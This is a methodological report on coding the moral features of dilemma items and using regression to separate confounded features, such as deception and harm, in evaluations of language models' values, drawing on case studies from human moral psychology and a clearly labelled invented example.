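# Coding the moral features of evaluation items and using regression to find what drives a model's choices

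## What the method does and the problem it answers

Evaluations of a language model's values usually present the model with dilemmas and record which option it picks. A model that tends to reject options involving deception may object to deception. But if those options also do more harm than the honest ones, the evaluator can't safely conclude this, because a model that responded only to harm would give much the same answers. To tell such explanations apart, people or other language models first code each dilemma by rating it on a list of morally relevant properties. The evaluator then runs a regression to estimate how far each property accounts for the model's choices, controlling for the others.

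An *item* is one dilemma with its answer options. A *feature* is a property of an item that someone can rate, such as how severe the harm is or whether anyone breaks a promise. The *intended feature* is the one whose effect on the model's choices the evaluation claims to measure, here deception. A *rival feature*, here harm, tends to rise and fall with the intended feature across the items and could explain the same choices. *Confounding* is the error of crediting the intended feature with an effect that belongs wholly or partly to a rival.

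The MoralChoice survey, introduced in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), has 687 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one clear-cut scenario, a scientist discovers flaws in their own research and can either publish a correction or keep promoting the original findings. The scenario falls under the rule against deceiving people, but continuing to promote the findings also neglects a professional duty and could hurt anyone who relies on them. A model that picks the correction may be responding to any of these features. Separating them requires a set of items in which some deceptions are harmless and some harms involve no deception.

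Dilemma writers tend not to produce many such items. A lie with no consequences makes a dull dilemma, so the lies in an evaluation are mostly ones that hurt somebody. The writing process can also make features occur together in other ways. For their ambiguous scenarios, Scherrer and colleagues instructed a language model to add a detail to each story that made breaking the rule more attractive, so in these items a broken rule regularly comes with a reason for breaking it.

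Some recent evaluations draw conclusions that confounding could undermine. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) infers how models rank 16 values from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas, and reports that models generally put privacy high and creativity low. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) labels options as honest or deceptive and reports that reasoning makes models more honest. Both findings may well be right, but confounding could also explain them. Models may choose the options that protect privacy because those options are also the cautious ones. Reasoning may steer models away from something else that the deceptive options have in common. Labels also hide differences of degree. *ManagerBench* (2025), an evaluation that sets safety against practical goals, asked people how harmful its "harmful" options were. The answers varied so much across types of harm and domains that the researchers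 made a separate set of the scenarios that people definitely saw as harmful.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and wrote that a benchmark should measure the phenomenon "and only the phenomenon". Their examples of confounding are mostly extra demands on the model, such as a strict answer format that weaker models fail to follow. A test of values is also confounded when an item contains another moral feature that could explain the model's choice. This is harder to notice because the model's answer does not look wrong.

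### Editing items, or rating them as they stand

One remedy is to edit a single feature of an item and leave the rest alone, so that the evaluator can attribute any change in the model's choice to that edit. Coding and regression instead leave the items unchanged and make the correction in the analysis. Evaluators who already have a fixed set of items use regression because many items no longer work once edited, and because results from a rewritten set cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

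Writing controlled variations of existing scenarios can mean discarding many of them. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from the 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios and had a language model produce up to three variations of each, changing only the context and keeping the actions and core outcomes fixed. After they removed variations that were infeasible or read unnaturally, 302 scenarios remained, and only 108 of those had all three variations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a more tightly controlled design, which raises one quantity, such as the damage from a chemical spill, in five steps and crosses these with five paraphrases that leave every moral feature unchanged. This design takes 10,500 trials per model to cover three scenarios.

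Some features are also much easier to edit than others. *Value Entanglement* (2026) varied moral value independently of grammatical quality across 68 sentences, which is feasible because a grammatical error need not change what a sentence means. Deception and harm are harder to separate. If the harm is removed from a lie, the agent may no longer have a reason to tell it, and the item then becomes a different dilemma.

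Fixed sets are the norm. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that 66 relied on static sets of cases. Bean and colleagues found that roughly four in ten of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. In their view, this makes it hard for evaluators to control what they measure.

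### The procedure in outline

The evaluator first lists the intended feature and every rival feature that could plausibly affect the choices. Moral philosophy and psychology offer ready-made lists. Scherrer and colleagues took theirs from the philosopher Bernard Gert, whose ten rules of common morality include prohibitions on killing, causing pain, deceiving, breaking promises and breaking the law. *Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* uses a longer list from psychology. People rated each of 150 short everyday stories on 13 dimensions, including harm, illegality, benefit to oneself and familiarity. Familiarity belongs on such a list if it might affect the answers, even though it is not a moral property.

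Coders then rate every item on every feature. A *coder* can be a person or a language model, as distinct from the model under evaluation. For MoralChoice, three annotators answered each question about an action, such as whether it directly results in a death or intentionally deceives someone, and the majority answer became the label. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, had two experts mark which factors were present in each of 206 stories from the cognitive science literature. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) uses a language model, which first proposes features as short statements, such as that the victim consented, and then marks whether each scenario has each feature.

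The coders should not see the answers of the model under evaluation. Someone who knows that the model rejected an option may well rate that option as a little more deceptive, and the regression would then reflect the coder's expectation. The best evidence for this worry comes from the life sciences, where Holman, Head and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, found that studies whose researchers knew which subjects were in which group tended to report larger effects than blind studies. They note that such bias is strongest when researchers expect a particular result and measure something subjective. Both conditions hold when an evaluator who suspects a model of objecting to deception rates how deceptive its options are. Blinding is easy here, since coders can finish their work before anyone runs the model.

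Next the evaluator collects several answers to each item, because a single answer cannot show whether a model always rejects an option or rejects it only slightly more often than not. The wording of the question and the order of the options can also affect the answer. Scherrer and colleagues therefore put every scenario in three question formats and both option orders, and sampled repeatedly at a temperature of 1, a setting at which a model's answer can vary between runs. Sauter and Schirmer adopted the same scheme and sampled each version ten times, which gave 60 answers per scenario.

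In the last two steps, the evaluator regresses the choices on the features and compares the resulting weights. The regression finds the set of weights, one per feature, that best predicts what the model chose. The evaluator then compares the weight on the intended feature with the weights on its rivals. If the weight on deception stays clearly away from zero when the regression includes harm and the other rivals, the original conclusion is better supported. If it falls to nearly zero, a rival accounted for the apparent effect of deception. Nie and colleagues had a related reason for examining each factor separately. Newer models agreed with people more often overall but weighed the individual factors quite differently from people, and the overall agreement rate did not show this difference.

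### An invented example

The numbers in the rest of this report come from an invented evaluation of 120 two-option dilemmas. In each one, option A deceives someone, to a degree that varies from item to item. Deception is the feature the evaluation is intended to test. The main rival explanation for the models' choices is harm to third parties, which has a correlation of 0.7 with deception across the items. Coders rate each item on both features, and also on illegality, promise-breaking and the number of people affected. Six models answer each item 10 times, which gives 7,200 responses, and the outcome is whether the model rejects option A.

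In one item, an assistant that handles a landlord's letters can tell the tenants that the boiler has passed its safety check when it has failed. This option rates high on deception and on harm. In another, the assistant can tell an employee that her surprise party is a budget meeting, which is just as untrue but hurts nobody. A correlation of 0.7 between deception and harm means that items like the first are common in the set and items like the second are rare. If the ratings follow a bell curve and one splits both features at their midpoints, about 45 items are high on both, 45 are low on both, and 30 are high on one and low on the other.

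A hypothetical model, separate from the six, chooses based on harm alone. It rejects option A 80% of the time when harm is high and 30% of the time when harm is low, however deceptive the option is.

| Deception | Harm | Items | Option A rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 45 | 80% |
| High | Low | 15 | 30% |
| Low | High | 15 | 80% |
| Low | Low | 45 | 30% |

An evaluator who looks only at deception averages over the first two rows and gets a rejection rate of 67.5%, while the last two rows average 42.5%. The model therefore appears to reject highly deceptive options 25 percentage points more often than mildly deceptive ones, although deception has no influence on its choices. Collecting more responses would not remove this gap, but comparing items with the same level of harm does. The rejection rate is 80% for high-harm items and 30% for low-harm items, whether deception is high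 or low.

### Coefficients and logits

A regression makes this like-with-like comparison for many features at once, where a table would soon run out of items. It gives each feature a weight, called a *coefficient*, which is the difference in choice associated with one more unit of that feature when the other features in the equation are equal. The sign gives the direction of the difference. *PluriHarms* (2026) applies a regression to people's ratings of how harmful various prompts to an AI system are. Features such as child harm and criminal activity have positive coefficients, so people tend to rate a prompt as more harmful the more strongly it involves these features. A coefficient measures only an association, because the comparison is equal only in the features that somebody rated, and only as far as the ratings are accurate.

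When the outcome is a choice between two options, analysts do not add up effects on the probability itself, because the sums could pass 100% or fall below zero. They use the *logit*, which is the logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability that the model rejects option A, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the equation for the invented example is

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + b₁ × deception + b₂ × harm + b₃ × illegality + b₄ × promise-breaking + b₅ × number affected

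Using the table above, a rejection rate of 42.5% converts to odds of 0.74 and a logit of −0.30, and a rate of 67.5% converts to odds of 2.08 and a logit of 0.73. If deception is the only feature in the equation, scored 1 for high and 0 for low, its coefficient is the difference between the two logits, 1.03. The same coefficient means a smaller change in probability when the model is already close to certain. Adding 1.03 to the logit raises a 90% rejection rate only to about 96%. When harm is added to the equation, scored in the same way, the coefficient on deception drops to zero and the coefficient on harm is 2.23, the difference in logits between 30% and 80%.

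Real choices are never this clean, and a real analysis would not split the ratings into two groups. In the full version of the example, each feature enters as a graded rating, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation across the 120 items. A coefficient of 0.5 on deception would then mean that if two options are equal on the other four features and one is a standard deviation more deceptive, its logit of rejection is 0.5 higher. The equation also needs random effects, which are extra terms that account for ten answers to one dilemma carrying less information than single answers to ten different ones.

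## How coded features changed findings in human moral psychology

Two well-known findings about human moral judgment changed when psychologists looked more closely at the dilemmas used in the studies. The first was about how long people take to approve of harming one person to save several. The second was about whether people care less about intent when judging disgusting acts than when judging harmful ones.

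### Personal and impersonal dilemmas

Most people approve of diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Most disapprove of pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path, although this also kills one and saves five. Joshua Greene and colleagues offered an explanation in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). According to their dual-process theory, the thought of pushing someone sets off an automatic emotional reaction against the act, while approving of it takes slower, more controlled reasoning about the lives saved.

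The researchers wanted to test this theory with brain scans, but scans are too noisy for a comparison of just two dilemmas. They needed one set of dilemmas like the footbridge case and another like the trolley switch, so they had to decide which features made a dilemma like one or the other. Greene (2009) recalls in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* that they did not know, so they guessed. They coded a dilemma as *personal* if the action would cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm did not come from deflecting an existing threat. They coded every other dilemma as *impersonal*. Pushing someone off the footbridge is personal by this definition, while diverting the trolley is impersonal because it deflects an existing threat.

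In personal dilemmas, people took longer to approve of the harmful act than to disapprove of it. In impersonal dilemmas, the two answers took about the same time. This is an *interaction*, meaning that the size of one difference (between approving and disapproving) depends on another variable (the type of dilemma). It fitted the theory well, since people would have had to overcome their emotional reaction before approving of a personal harm.

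McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009), in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, traced this interaction to a small number of the dilemmas. They used an *item analysis*, which treats each dilemma rather than each participant as the unit and so can show whether an effect holds across the set. According to Moore, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research*, McGuire's team removed every dilemma in which fewer than 5% of people approved of the action. The interaction then disappeared. Personal dilemmas took longer to answer overall than impersonal ones, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that links them to fast, automatic reactions.

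Approving a personal harm appeared to take longer than disapproving of one because the personal set included harms with no compelling justification. Nearly everyone rejected these quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproving. Hardly anyone approved of them, so the average time for approving still came almost entirely from the difficult cases. In dilemmas with a real conflict, neither answer took reliably longer than the other.

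Coders could have rated in advance whether each harm had a good justification. The personal label covered dilemmas with and without one, and averaging over the whole set hid the difference. Rating justification directly would also have been cleaner than the 5% rule, which selects dilemmas by the answers people gave. Low approval is only a rough sign of a weak justification, because people may also reject a well-justified harm that they find especially repugnant.

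Greene conceded that his original response times did not support the theory. The psychologist Liane Young had already pointed out the same flaw to him, and he and his colleagues had since run a study that avoided it. They used only dilemmas in which the harm had a clear rationale and people tended to disagree. Participants judged them both normally and under *cognitive load*, with a second task taking up some of their attention. The load slowed people down when they approved of the harm but not when they disapproved, and an item analysis gave the same result. Since the study did not compare personal with impersonal dilemmas, its result does not depend on whether that distinction picks out the right features.

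Greene also objected that McGuire and colleagues had conflated the dual-process theory with the personal/impersonal coding. According to the theory, something about pushing a person provokes an emotional reaction. The coding was a guess about what provokes it, and Greene listed several alternatives. The harm on the footbridge is intended, is more direct, involves physical contact, and requires doing something to the victim. None of this is true of diverting the trolley, so comparing the two cases cannot show which feature provokes the reaction. Greene therefore defended the theory by giving up any reliance on the coding, which he and his colleagues had already expected to revise or replace.

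Greene still had to explain why people took no longer to approve than to disapprove in the difficult dilemmas. For a tentative answer, he split the participants in the cognitive load study by how often they approved. Without the load, frequent approvers were faster to approve than to disapprove, and infrequent approvers were slower to approve. These opposite patterns could cancel out in an average over all participants, just as a few odd dilemmas had distorted the average over items. He left the idea for future research.

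Moore and colleagues defended the personal/impersonal distinction using better-matched dilemmas. Greene's original personal dilemmas were longer and more complex than the impersonal ones, which could affect response times on its own. The new set had 24 scenarios, each with a personal and an impersonal ending that differed in length by at most two words. In one, the crew of a damaged submarine can get air only by opening a hatch that will crush an unconscious crewmate. The participant either shoves the hatch open (personal) or releases it with an emergency switch (impersonal). No participant saw both versions of a scenario, but every scenario appeared in both categories, so a badly constructed one could not distort only one side of the comparison.

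In an item analysis of data from an earlier study with these dilemmas, people approved less of the personal killings overall and in 20 of the 24 scenarios. The overall difference remained significant in every reanalysis that left out a dilemma. People also answered the personal dilemmas faster, the opposite of what McGuire and colleagues had found in Greene's data, but this result held up in only 75% of the reanalyses.

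Moore and colleagues then gave the same dilemmas to students in the United States and Hong Kong. They also varied whether the victim would die anyway and whether the killing would save the participant as well as other people. Approval of personal killings was lower than approval of impersonal ones in all eight comparisons across the two samples, by 5 to 16 percentage points, so directness does seem to matter. But approval rose by more when the victim was going to die anyway and when the participant's own life was at stake, and an evaluator who coded only directness would have missed these larger effects.

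The researchers also returned to the claim that approving of a personal harm takes more mental effort. They suspected that average response times could hide this extra effort, so they modelled the times as a bell curve plus a long tail of slow responses. Psychologists have linked a longer tail to conflict between competing responses. In the earlier data on personal dilemmas, the tail added an average of about 1.9 seconds to approvals and 1.5 seconds to disapprovals, while the centre of the bell curve was nearly the same for both. The American students showed a similar difference, but the Hong Kong students showed only a trend.

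This evidence is weaker than the evidence on approval rates. The tests counted only differences in the predicted direction, and a longer tail does not necessarily mean more conflict. Some of the pairs also differ in more than directness. In one scenario, a rowboat cannot hold all the children who have fallen into freezing water. The participant throws one child overboard to make room for another in the first version, and rows away and leaves a child behind in the second. People who think that killing is worse than letting die would approve of the second version more often, even if directness made no difference to them. Rating each pair for whether it contrasts killing with letting die would let researchers check whether directness still matters when both versions involve killing.

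### Harm and purity

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others developed, divides moral concerns into domains such as harm and purity. Purity covers acts such as incest, eating taboo foods and drinking urine. Researchers have asked whether people judge these acts by a separate psychological mechanism, and some of the best-known evidence for one comes from studies of intent. In four experiments that Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe published in 2011, people thought it much worse to poison a coworker's coffee on purpose than by accident, but intent made far less difference to their judgments of impure acts.

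Sweetman and McManus point out in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent* that those experiments used only two harmful acts and four impure ones in total. With so few acts, any other difference between the two groups could be mistaken for a difference between harm and purity. In *Impure or Just Weird?*, Gray and Keeney (2015) argued that this had happened across much of the research on the two domains. They presented evidence that typical impure acts were weirder and less severe than the harmful acts researchers compared them with. Washing your mouth out with urine, for example, seems stranger than poisoning someone but much less serious.

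Gray and Keeney also tested a related finding, that people judge impure acts more leniently than harmful ones but think worse of the person's character. When they controlled for weirdness and severity, the weirdness of an act predicted judgments of character better than its moral domain did. This makes sense if people take bizarre behaviour as a sign of bad character, whatever kind of wrong it involves. The original researchers had not rated weirdness, and the label "purity" had served as a proxy for it.

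Supporters of moral foundations theory objected to the conclusions that Gray and his colleagues drew from work of this kind. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Schein and Gray suggested that their group had disconfirmed the theory "on its own terms", because they had used its scenarios and definitions. Haidt, Graham and Ditto replied in another post for the society that the group had attacked a straw man. They hold only that people are born prepared to moralise certain kinds of concern, which culture then develops. The version under attack treats each moral foundation as a sealed-off mental module that responds to one kind of content, so a purity violation that people also see as harmful would count against the theory.

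They also complained that Gray's group had quietly weakened its claim from "all morality comes down to harm" to "harm is central". Both objections are compatible with the finding that the usual purity scenarios are weird, but they limit what follows from it. If the scenarios are confounded, the experiments that used them are poor evidence for a separate purity mechanism, but the mechanism may still exist.

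Boots (2025), in *Disentangling Weirdness from Moral Purity*, tested the weirdness explanation by adding harmful acts that were also weird, which earlier comparisons had lacked. He examined another reported difference between the domains: people judge a harm more severely when there is more of it, but the amount matters less for impurity. If weirdness were the reason, the amount should matter less for weird harms too. In a sample of 314 people, the amount affected judgments of both ordinary and weird harms but not of impure acts. This counts against weirdness as an explanation for that difference, but it does not settle the question about intent.

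In *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations* (2020), Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur took up that question and found further problems with the old scenarios. In one of Young and Saxe's scenarios, a person's partner freezes the meat of their dead dog, and the person later eats it. In the accidental version, the person thinks the meat is beef, but the partner still kept the dog for food on purpose. Participants who called this version wrong may have been thinking of the partner. The accidental harm scenarios contained no such deliberate act. This could explain why the average wrongness rating fell from 6.68 for intentional harm to 2.05 for accidental harm, but only from 6.29 to 5.28 for eating something taboo.

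The impure acts in earlier studies were also often things that people did to themselves, while the harmful acts had other victims. Two groups of researchers had already tried to separate who was affected from the domain of the act, using eight acts each. Sweetman and McManus note that one of these studies still found a difference in the effect of intent, though it was smaller than most of those Young and Saxe found. They note that the other found no significant difference, but had only 22 participants.

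Kupfer and colleagues wrote 14 new scenarios about everyday acts that affect other people. Each scenario had a harmful and a disgusting version, and each version could be intentional or accidental. In one, Jason bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains either bits of glass or weevils, which he either notices or does not. The 237 participants rated the disgusting versions as much more disgusting than the harmful ones, but not as significantly more or less harmful. The scenarios therefore separated disgust from harm, although nobody rated how weird the acts were.

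On a wrongness scale from 0 to 6, intent added 2.85 points for harmful acts and 2.33 points for disgusting ones. If intent had the same effect in both domains, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time (p = 0.079). This is above the usual 5% cut-off, and Kupfer and colleagues concluded that intent matters equally in both domains.

Their second study was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. It compared ten of the everyday disgusting acts with ten abnormal ones from the older literature, such as eating a pet dog. Each of the 401 participants judged one scenario. Intent added 2.94 points for the everyday acts and 2.66 for the abnormal ones, and the difference was not significant. If weirdness made people disregard intent, the effect should have been clearly smaller for the abnormal acts. The result therefore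 gives little support to Gray and Keeney's explanation as applied to intent. It makes flaws such as the partner who keeps the dog meat a more likely cause of the older findings.

Sweetman and McManus argued that the first study had not shown that intent matters equally. They calculated that, with 14 scenarios, the chance of detecting a small difference (0.2 standard deviations) was at most about 25%, and that recruiting more than 250 people would not have raised it. Extra participants make the estimate for each scenario more precise, but they cannot show whether the same difference would appear in other scenarios.

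So the two researchers wrote four new variants of each scenario, bringing the total to 70, and collected judgments from 226 people. Intent raised wrongness ratings by 1.31 standard deviations for harmful acts and 1.04 for impure ones, a statistically significant difference of 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.41). On the rating scale, the difference was 0.49 points, almost the same as the 0.51 they calculated from Kupfer and colleagues' data. The larger set of scenarios made it possible to distinguish this difference from chance.

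Weirdness could still explain the gap between the domains, because participants rated the impure acts as weirder even in this more carefully matched set. When Sweetman and McManus adjusted for the weirdness ratings, the gap barely changed in standard deviations, from 0.27 to 0.26, but fell by about a fifth in points, from 0.49 to 0.39. It changed less in standard deviations because weirdness explains some of the variation in wrongness ratings, so the adjusted analysis divides by a smaller standard deviation. Weirdness may account for some of the gap, but most of it remains on either measure.

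Adjusting for weirdness may also remove some of the moral judgment that the researchers want to explain. The same participants rated each act's weirdness just after judging how wrong it was, and they rated intentional acts as much weirder than accidental ones. They may have called an act weird partly because they had just condemned it. Separate coders who rated the acts without judging their wrongness would have avoided this problem.

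The choice of regression also mattered. Many participants gave ratings at either end of the scale, and a standard regression treats each step on the scale as the same size and ignores where the scale ends. Sweetman and McManus therefore also used an ordinal regression, which assumes only that higher ratings mean greater wrongness. It gave a larger difference between the domains, 0.39 standard deviations on the underlying scale, or 0.36 after adjusting for weirdness. The same method also made the difference in the original data from Kupfer and colleagues significant (p = 0.04). That result is weak evidence by itself, since its confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.94 and a Bayesian version was inconclusive.

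Sweetman and McManus conclude that people do give intent somewhat less weight when judging impure acts than when judging harmful ones. They think this could come from separate mechanisms for harm and purity, or from a single mechanism that uses information about intent differently in each. Ratings of the scenarios cannot show which is right, because both predict the same difference in judgments.

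Writing new scenarios changed the result far more than adjusting for weirdness did. In Young and Saxe's comparison of harm with taboo eating, the effect of intent differed by about 3.6 points. In the newer scenarios it differed by about half a point, and adjusting for weirdness reduced that by only a tenth of a point. But the new scenarios were less strange than the old ones, always affected other people, had more similar settings, and described accidents that were more fully accidental, so it is unclear which change made the difference smaller. To find out, researchers would need to rate the old and new scenarios on each of these features and analyse them together.

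## Choosing the features and rating the items

Weirdness became a rival explanation for the purity findings only after someone thought to rate the items for it. An evaluation of a language model likewise depends on a good list of features and accurate ratings.

### Where feature lists come from

One way to choose features is to collect those that mattered in earlier experiments. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) did this in *Moral judgment reloaded* for dilemmas in which killing one person saves several others. They revised 46 dilemmas from the sets that Greene's and Moore's teams had used, and classified each on four features.

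| Feature | Question | Dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Personal force | Does the agent carry out the harm directly, or only start a process that causes it? | 23 direct, 23 indirect |
| Benefit recipient | Is the agent's own life also at stake? | 23 yes, 23 no |
| Evitability | Would the victim have died anyway? | 22 yes, 24 no |
| Intentionality | Is harming the victim the means of saving the others, or a side effect? | 28 means, 18 side effect |

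Older dilemmas often varied these features together. In Moore's set, every personal dilemma used the victim as a means, while the impersonal dilemmas were split evenly between means and side effects. Someone who objected only to using people as means would therefore have appeared to object to personal force. In the revised set, 16 of the 23 personal dilemmas and 12 of the 23 impersonal ones use the victim as a means, so the two features have a correlation of only about 0.18. Christensen and colleagues found that all four features and their interactions affected people's judgments, so an evaluator who tests one feature should consider the other three as alternative explanations for the result.

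They also asked 62 students to rate how emotionally arousing each dilemma was, from 1 to 7. Dilemmas that put the agent's own life at stake averaged 6.02, versus 5.70 for the others, and personal dilemmas averaged slightly higher than impersonal ones. But all 16 combinations of the four features averaged between 5.58 and 6.24. A rating that varies so little across items can't explain much of the variation in choices, even if arousal matters a lot in other settings.

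The four features are too narrow for most evaluations of language models. Christensen and colleagues removed every dilemma that did not involve killing, partly because lying or stealing may seem less serious alongside killing. As a result, their list does not cover deception or broken promises.

*Iranian and American Moral Judgments for Everyday Dilemmas Are Mostly Similar* uses a broader list of 13 ratings, which Knutson and colleagues developed for everyday stories in ten categories, such as lying, compassion and unfaithfulness. Besides harm, illegality, benefit to oneself and two kinds of familiarity, the ratings cover emotional intensity, emotional aversion, benefit to others, premeditation, violation of social norms, socialness, frequency and moral appropriateness.

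Knutson's team ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain why some ratings rise and fall together. They left out frequency and familiarity, which they did not count as moral, and reduced the other ten ratings to three factors. The first, norm violation, covers harm, illegality, violation of social norms, benefit to others and moral appropriateness. The second, intention, covers premeditation and benefit to oneself. The third, social affect, covers the two emotional ratings and socialness. When 25 people in Tehran rated a Persian translation of the stories, the same three factors appeared, although socialness no longer clearly belonged to any of them. The sample was small and consisted of university-educated hospital staff, but the result suggests that the grouping is not unique to Americans.

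These factors mainly show an evaluator which features will be hard to separate. Harm and illegality belong to the same factor, but a model that refuses to break the law is not the same as one that refuses to hurt people. An evaluator needs both ratings to tell these models apart, even if combining correlated features is sometimes justified.

Researchers can also start with far too many features and remove the ones that do not help. Over and Greenberg, in *Research Report*, took this approach for the website Clearer Thinking. They listed 38 principles that might explain why someone considers an action wrong, and had two language models rate 323 scenarios on each principle. Then 359 participants in the United States each judged about 130 of the scenarios by how immoral they were. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each participant to estimate how much weight that person gave to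 each principle.

Over and Greenberg removed principles that were vague, that hardly improved the predictions, or that had a positive weight for very few people. This left 15: abuse of power, authority, Christianity, dishonesty, emotional pain, harm to vulnerable people, impurity, inequality, loyalty, prejudice, property rights, social contract, social taboos, unfairness and utilitarianism. These explained 47% of the variance in the median participant's judgments. Dishonesty was the most widely shared principle, but it had a weight of zero for 14% of participants. They note that these people may still care about dishonesty, because related principles may already account for their judgments.

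The same overlap makes their method of shortening the list risky for testing rival explanations. They dropped physical pain because it helped to predict very few people's judgments once the other principles were in the equation. That is sensible for prediction, but if people do object to physical pain, dropping the rating shifts pain's effect to related features, such as harm to vulnerable people. An evaluator should keep a plausible rival on the list even if it adds little to the predictions.

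A language model can also propose the features, as in *Morality is Contextual*. The researchers collected judgments of 300 scenarios from 101 people, who could blame or support the agent, or stay neutral. For each type of action, such as stealing or euthanasia, an algorithm grouped scenarios that had received similar judgments. A language model then looked for features that the scenarios in one group shared and the other groups lacked. Predictions from these features matched the majority judgment in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when language models predicted the judgment directly.

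This method can find features that no one would have predicted from theory, but it relies on the outcomes to find them. With enough possible features, some will distinguish the blamed scenarios from the supported ones by chance. In the paper's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger walking toward his barn late at night. The features include "Rural barn" and "Late at night", which may not have influenced anyone, and "Armed attacker", although nothing in the scenario indicates that the stranger is armed. An evaluator using this method can have the model propose features from half of the items and then test them on the other half.

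The evaluator should fix the list of features before looking at the evaluated model's choices, wherever the list comes from. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to keep adding rival features until the intended feature loses its effect, or to stop adding them while it still has one.

### Writing the coding scheme

A coding scheme defines each feature and specifies how to record it. Coders can use yes/no codes for features that are either present or absent, such as a broken promise, but they need a scale for features that vary in degree, such as harm.

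Scales work better when coders know what the numbers mean. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) studied whether people change their moral judgments when they learn how others voted. They used 135 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had a language model rate the stakes of each from 1 to 7. A 1 meant a matter of taste or a mild annoyance that people would forget within days. A 3 meant real but limited consequences, such as hurt feelings or the loss of a small sum of money, and a 5 meant lasting ones, such as a damaged close relationship. A 7 meant life-altering stakes, such as physical safety or the custody of a child.

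Descriptions like these are called *anchors*. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* that without anchors, a language model may rate a superficial feature, such as fluent or promotional language in a business plan, instead of the intended one.

Anchors can also help coders distinguish between features. Over and Greenberg's prompt for abuse of power gives examples that score 0, 3, 7 and 10, and then adds someone who poisons a wealthy neighbour's pet out of spite. This scores 0 because it involves no position of power, even though it is extremely immoral. The other examples are less helpful, because a coder could reproduce their scores by rating how bad each act is overall. The 3 is a supervisor who denies someone a promotion out of personal dislike, and the 10 is a chief executive who embezzles money and threatens the employees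 who try to expose it. In the invented evaluation, the surprise party would make a good anchor for the deception scale, since the employee is completely deceived but comes to no harm.

A scale with more points is not always more informative. When Chen's team had people rate how certain Reddit commenters sounded, the raters agreed more with a four-point scale than with a five-point one (0.69 compared with 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

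Coders should also rate one feature at a time. People who think badly of an act may give it high scores on everything, which psychologists call a *halo effect*, and this makes the features look more correlated than they are. Chen and colleagues originally had the model rate severity, reversibility, the type of harm and several other properties in a single pass, but abandoned this version partly because most of the ratings followed severity so closely. That was reasonable for describing the dilemmas, but an evaluator who suspects that one of the dropped properties is a rival explanation should first have coders rate it separately. If its correlation with severity shrinks, some of that correlation came from the coding and not from the items.

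#### Rating both options

A model that chooses between two options may be responding to either one. It might reject a harmful lie because the lie is bad, or accept it because telling the truth would be worse. Coders should therefore rate each option separately, and the evaluator can subtract one score from the other. If lying to the tenants about the boiler scores 6 for harm and telling the truth scores 2, the difference is 4. In the invented evaluation, each rating is option A's score minus option B's.

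Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, used a similar scheme for 100 dilemmas adapted from DailyDilemmas, a collection of everyday moral dilemmas. In one, a teacher sees a close friend and fellow teacher bullying students. Annotators recorded whether staying silent and reporting the bullying would each be good, neutral or bad for the friend. They also recorded that staying silent was better for the friend overall, though most of them chose to report the bullying.

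#### Length, wording and familiarity

Like familiarity, the length and wording of a dilemma can affect choices without being moral features. Christensen and colleagues cut their personal dilemmas to an average of 130 words and their impersonal ones to 135. They also standardised where the words "kill" and "save" appeared, because earlier research had found that people lean toward inaction when the wording is about killing and toward action when it is about saving.

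Other details gave people an extra reason to choose one option. In an older dilemma about a nuclear reactor, participants could sacrifice the foreman of a plant suspected of breaking safety rules. Christensen's team removed the suspicion, since people may find it easier to sacrifice someone who seems responsible for the danger. In two other dilemmas, they removed a promise that nobody would find out.

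Evaluators who cannot rewrite their items can code these properties instead. A program can count the words in each option and the number of people saved, and it will make no rating errors. Coders can mark whether an item describes the victim as at fault, includes a promise of secrecy, or resembles a famous dilemma. Resemblance matters because a language model may have learned a standard answer to a dilemma like the trolley problem from its training text.

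#### Leaving out the verdict

A rating that is itself a verdict on the act should stay out of the regression, however well it predicts the choices, because it can't explain the verdict. Moral appropriateness, which is on Knutson's list, is a rating of this kind. In the American data, it had a loading of −0.956 on the norm violation factor, and violation of social norms had a loading of 0.947. A loading near 1 or −1 means that a rating follows the factor very closely, so raters seem to have given almost the same answer to both questions, with the scale reversed.

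Suppose people judge how wrong an option is by adding up its deception and its harm, and the model chooses in the same way. Their wrongness ratings would then predict the model's choices as well as deception and harm do together. With all three in the regression, the evaluator could not separate their effects. The evaluator would learn that the model rejects what people consider wrong, but not why.

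Adding a verdict also changes what the coefficient on deception means. The regression would then compare options that are equally wrong but differ in how deceptive they are, so the more deceptive option must be less harmful. Even a model that strongly avoids deception might show no preference between them.

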